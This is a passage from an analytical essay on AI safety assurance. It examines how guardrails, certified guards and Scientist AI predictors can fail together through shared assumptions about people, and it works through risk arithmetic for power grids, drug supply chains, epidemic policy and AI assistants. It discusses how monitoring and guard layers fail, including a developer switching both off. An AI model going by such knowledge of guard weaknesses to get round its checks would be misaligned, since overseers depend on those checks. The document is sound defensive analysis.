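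Knight and Leveson caution that their result covers one task and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They say that using several versions may still improve reliability, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

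More testing is unlikely to show whether two channels in a critical system fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. If two channels each failed once in 10,000 demands, testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that the pair is as reliable as independence predicts.

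The question has become practical again because writing many versions of a program now takes little effort with AI, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Two AI-written programs could easily have more in common than two written by students, since developers train many models on much the same text.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about AI safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided. They compare seven techniques, including Scientist AI but not guaranteed-safe AI, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes. One is that developers may be unwilling to accept the extra cost or lower performance that safety requires.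 For example, a developer who tires of false alarms could switch off both the guardrail and the guard.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the rest, even if those techniques fail more often. For example, if the guardrail misses one dangerous action in 1,000, adding an independent check that misses one in ten cuts the risk to one in 10,000. A check that misses only one in 1,000 adds nothing if it misses the same ones as the guardrail.

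### Two checks with one model of people

The guardrail and the proof can both fail if they rely on the same wrong assumption about how people will behave. Suppose the guardrail approves the midnight charging discount because it predicts that no more than 250,000 car owners will respond at once, and the guard's certificate assumes the same limit. If 500,000 respond at once, both checks fail, even though they work in different ways.

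Suppose the shared model of people is wrong with probability 0.01, and that when it is wrong, both checks fail together one time in ten. The risk is then at least 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, a hundred times the bound of 0.00001 for separate checks. This can happen even if the figures for each check are no worse than before. If the guardrail fails only when the shared model is wrong, it still misses one dangerous action in 1,000 on average. If the guard is imperfect only when the shared model is wrong, its probability of imperfection is still 0.01. But because they now fail together, the system is no safer than the guardrail alone.

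In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the shared model belongs in C. Their method is even more pessimistic because it treats any common fault as certain to defeat both channels, which would make C equal to 0.01. With either calculation, a better proof or guardrail barely changes the total until somebody improves the model of people.

Tests can help if they include the conditions in which the model is wrong. If a fault in the model defeats both checks one time in ten, 50 dangerous test cases without a joint failure would lower the probability that the model is wrong from 0.01 to about 0.00005. But tests under the old tariff can't include people's response to the new one, so they would leave that probability at 0.01.

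In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar conclusion about machines that use AI to perceive their surroundings. If a self-driving car's vision system fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same picture of the road will approve driving on. They conclude that nobody can assure such a guard, even after verifying its code. Giving the guard separate sensors and software should help, but they know of no feasible way to prove that the guard and the vision system would fail independently.

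They prefer guards that don't need the difficult model. An AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays within a permitted volume of air, and a conventional navigation system can check that without analysing what the AI is doing. Designers can sometimes change the job to make such a guard possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on a track separate from other traffic. For car charging, a guard could switch off chargers when the grid's frequency falls, without forecasting what the owners will do.

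Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed-safe AI speculative and doubt that anyone can currently assure an AI component from the inside. The alternative they recommend still resembles the second arrangement, with an AI-based safety system handling most problems smoothly and a simple, thoroughly checked backup dealing with the rest. The AI-based system can be useful without proof because it makes crude interventions such as emergency braking less frequent.

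### Dividing the system

In the third arrangement, engineers certify the physical parts, represent people by a wide set of possible behaviours, and use Scientist AI to look for behaviours the set leaves out.

The first two steps combine two suggestions from Dalrymple and colleagues, which are to mix levels of rigour and to model people nondeterministically. The sensors might meet the top level in the researchers' ranking, a specification that holds in every possible world, while the social parts meet a lower level. The verifier then has to check every combination of the behaviours listed for people.

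The verifier can cover every on/off combination of a million chargers by checking total demand from 0 to 7 GW, because only the total matters in a model with a single frequency. It doesn't have to check each of the 2 to the power of a million combinations separately.

To combine the parts, engineers need a modelling language that can handle both probabilities and plain lists of possibilities. One aim of Ammann's programme thesis for ARIA is a framework that includes both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. Engineers could then write a proof that uses a failure rate for a relay without having to assume one for an untried tariff.

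A behaviour outside the set defeats the guarantee, however wide the set is. The first stage of the midnight discount involves 250,000 chargers of 7 kW each. The certificate covers every case of them switching on or off, including all at once, which changes demand by 1.75 GW. But some electric cars can also feed power back into the grid. If all 250,000 cars are supplying 7 kW at midnight and then start charging, each changes the balance by 14 kW, for a total of 3.5 GW. The frequency falls below 49.5 Hz in about a second and approaches 49.03 Hz, even if the battery can keep raising its output. As with the water tank's burst pipe, the proof is sound, but its list of behaviours leaves out feeding power back.

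Scientist AI might find a gap like this, since carmakers publish what their cars can do. Engineers who learned of it could add the behaviour to the set and rerun the verifier. They would find that the first stage is safe for only about 128,000 such cars.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the engineers' set leaves out a behaviour that will cause a failure, and that Scientist AI would find four in five such omissions. The remaining risk is 0.4 per cent, plus whatever risk the certificate allows. This is still thousands of times higher than one in a million, but it is a fifth of the original risk.

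The predictor's mistakes also do less damage here than when it supplies the whole model. If it misses a behaviour, the system is no less safe than it would have been without the predictor, provided the engineers still search as carefully themselves. If it lists a behaviour that never happens, the engineers waste money on a larger battery. Either way, the proof still holds for the behaviours already in the set.

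The four-in-five figure may be too high, for the reason Knight and Leveson found. The behaviours the engineers missed are probably harder to think of than those they listed, and the predictor may miss them too because it learned largely from what people have written. Engineers could test the predictor by hiding some known behaviours and counting how many it finds, but a good score wouldn't show that it can find behaviours nobody has thought of.

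### Four domains

Ammann's thesis lists energy dispatch, vaccine and drug supply chains, and epidemiology among the possible applications of verified AI, but it doesn't discuss combining verified AI with Scientist AI. Nobody seems to have tested the combination in these domains or in a general assistant. The verdicts in the table are therefore inferences from the arithmetic and evidence above, and the figures in the examples that follow are invented.

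| Domain | What engineers can certify | What somebody has to predict | Does the pairing help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | The frequency stays within its limits for shocks up to a stated size | How large the shocks will be and how many customers will act together | Yes |
| Medicine supply chain | The depot never runs out, within stated limits on orders and delivery times | Factory closures, export bans and hoarding | Probably, outside a crisis |
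| Epidemic policy | The models are consistent, and the response rule works if its assumptions hold | How people change their behaviour and how the disease changes | A little |
| General assistant | Limits on payments, files and software | Whether an answer will harm the person who follows it | Mainly for the actions a guard can check |

The grid controller can use both of the better arrangements. Engineers can certify the battery for a wide set of behaviours and add a guard that switches off chargers when the measured frequency falls. The guard counts as imperfect if it acts too slowly or controls too few chargers for the largest shocks. If the Predictor gives a 0.5 per cent chance that the year's largest imbalance will exceed the certificate's bound, and the guard has a 2 per cent chance of being imperfect, the frequency has at most a 0.01 per cent chance of leaving its band that year.

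If the Predictor is wrong and the true chance of a larger imbalance is 5 per cent, the bound rises to 0.001, which is still much better than relying on the Predictor alone. The bound holds only if the guard doesn't share the Predictor's mistakes. Defences can share mistakes, as in the 2019 power cut, when the automatic disconnection and the grid's other defences relied on outdated assumptions about small generators.

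Part of the medicine supply chain problem is much like the water tank. Suppose a depot keeps at least 40,000 packs of a drug in stock and on order combined. If hospitals take at most 1,000 packs a day and every order arrives within 30 days, the depot always has at least 10,000 packs in stock, because over any 30 days everything on order at the start will arrive and at most 30,000 packs will leave.

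Both limits depend on people and events that the depot doesn't control. If a factory closes and deliveries take 90 days, the depot would need 100,000 packs to keep the same margin, and some drugs expire too soon to be stored in that quantity. The two limits can also fail together, because news of a closure may lead hospitals to hoard. If a closure has a 2 per cent chance in a given year and hoarding has a 3 per cent chance, the chance of both in the same year is 0.06 per cent if they are independent, but at least 1 per cent if half of all closures cause hoarding. Scientist AI could be valuable for finding links like this, as it could be for correlated power station failures.

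The depot can also protect against hoarding by limiting hospitals to their usual orders, which makes 1,000 packs a day a rule instead of a prediction. But if patients need 2,000 packs a day during an outbreak, the depot keeps its certificate while half of that need goes unmet. The specification about stock is only a substitute for one about patients, and in a crisis the depot can meet the first without meeting the second. ARIA's supply-chain project has produced models but no certificate, so even the easier part remains untested in practice.

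**Epidemic policy.** Errors in predicting people's behaviour grow much faster in an epidemic. If 10 per cent more car owners than expected respond to a discount, the jump in demand is 10 per cent larger. But if the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) is 10 per cent higher than expected, the tenth round of infection has 2.6 times as many new cases as expected.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases now, and the specification allows at most 2,000 new cases in any of the next ten rounds. If people follow the rules, the reproduction number is 0.9 and the tenth round has about 350 cases. If many of them don't, it is 1.2 and the tenth round has about 6,200. The policy meets the specification only if the reproduction number stays below about 1.07, so it would be ruled out by any set of behaviours wide enough to include widespread non-compliance, as a safe set would have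 to be.

A policy that responds to the case count does better. Suppose the government imposes stricter rules after any round with more than 1,300 cases, and the rules take effect one round late. With a reproduction number of up to 1.2, the first round above 1,300 has at most 1,560 cases and the next at most 1,872. If the stricter rules then bring the reproduction number below 1, cases never exceed 2,000, which a verifier could easily check.

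The proof and the Predictor's forecast for the policy still depend on people obeying the stricter rules, so both fail if people are too tired of restrictions to comply. The government also has no simple guard that can stop an epidemic by itself, and doing nothing isn't safe. The verifier could still catch inconsistent models, and Scientist AI could suggest which assumptions to check, but the certificate would add little assurance about how many people fall ill.

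Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hazards of a general-purpose system, such as an AI assistant, include those of every function people might use it for, in every setting. Nobody can write a full list of these. For advice, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a different specification, that an AI never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but note that this would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs.

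Scientist AI could offer a substitute, since its Predictor estimates the probability of harm. Engineers could then prove that the surrounding software never releases an answer the guardrail has rejected. This certificate would rule out bugs that let an answer skip the check. It wouldn't show that the answers are harmless, because a neural network would still be interpreting a definition of harm written in ordinary language. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications of that kind at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7.

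A certified guard can do more about actions such as making payments or deleting files. Suppose these account for a tenth of the dangerous things people ask the assistant to do, and harmful advice accounts for the rest. If the guardrail misses one in 1,000 of both kinds and the guard is imperfect with probability 0.01, the risk for each dangerous request is at most

0.1 × 0.00001 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.000901

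The guard therefore removes only about a tenth of the risk that the guardrail leaves. Designers can raise that share by giving the assistant a narrower job. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system for medical advice does not need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so it should be unable to. If an assistant did little except manage payments and files, and the guard covered nine in ten of the dangerous requests, the risk would fall to about 0.00011.
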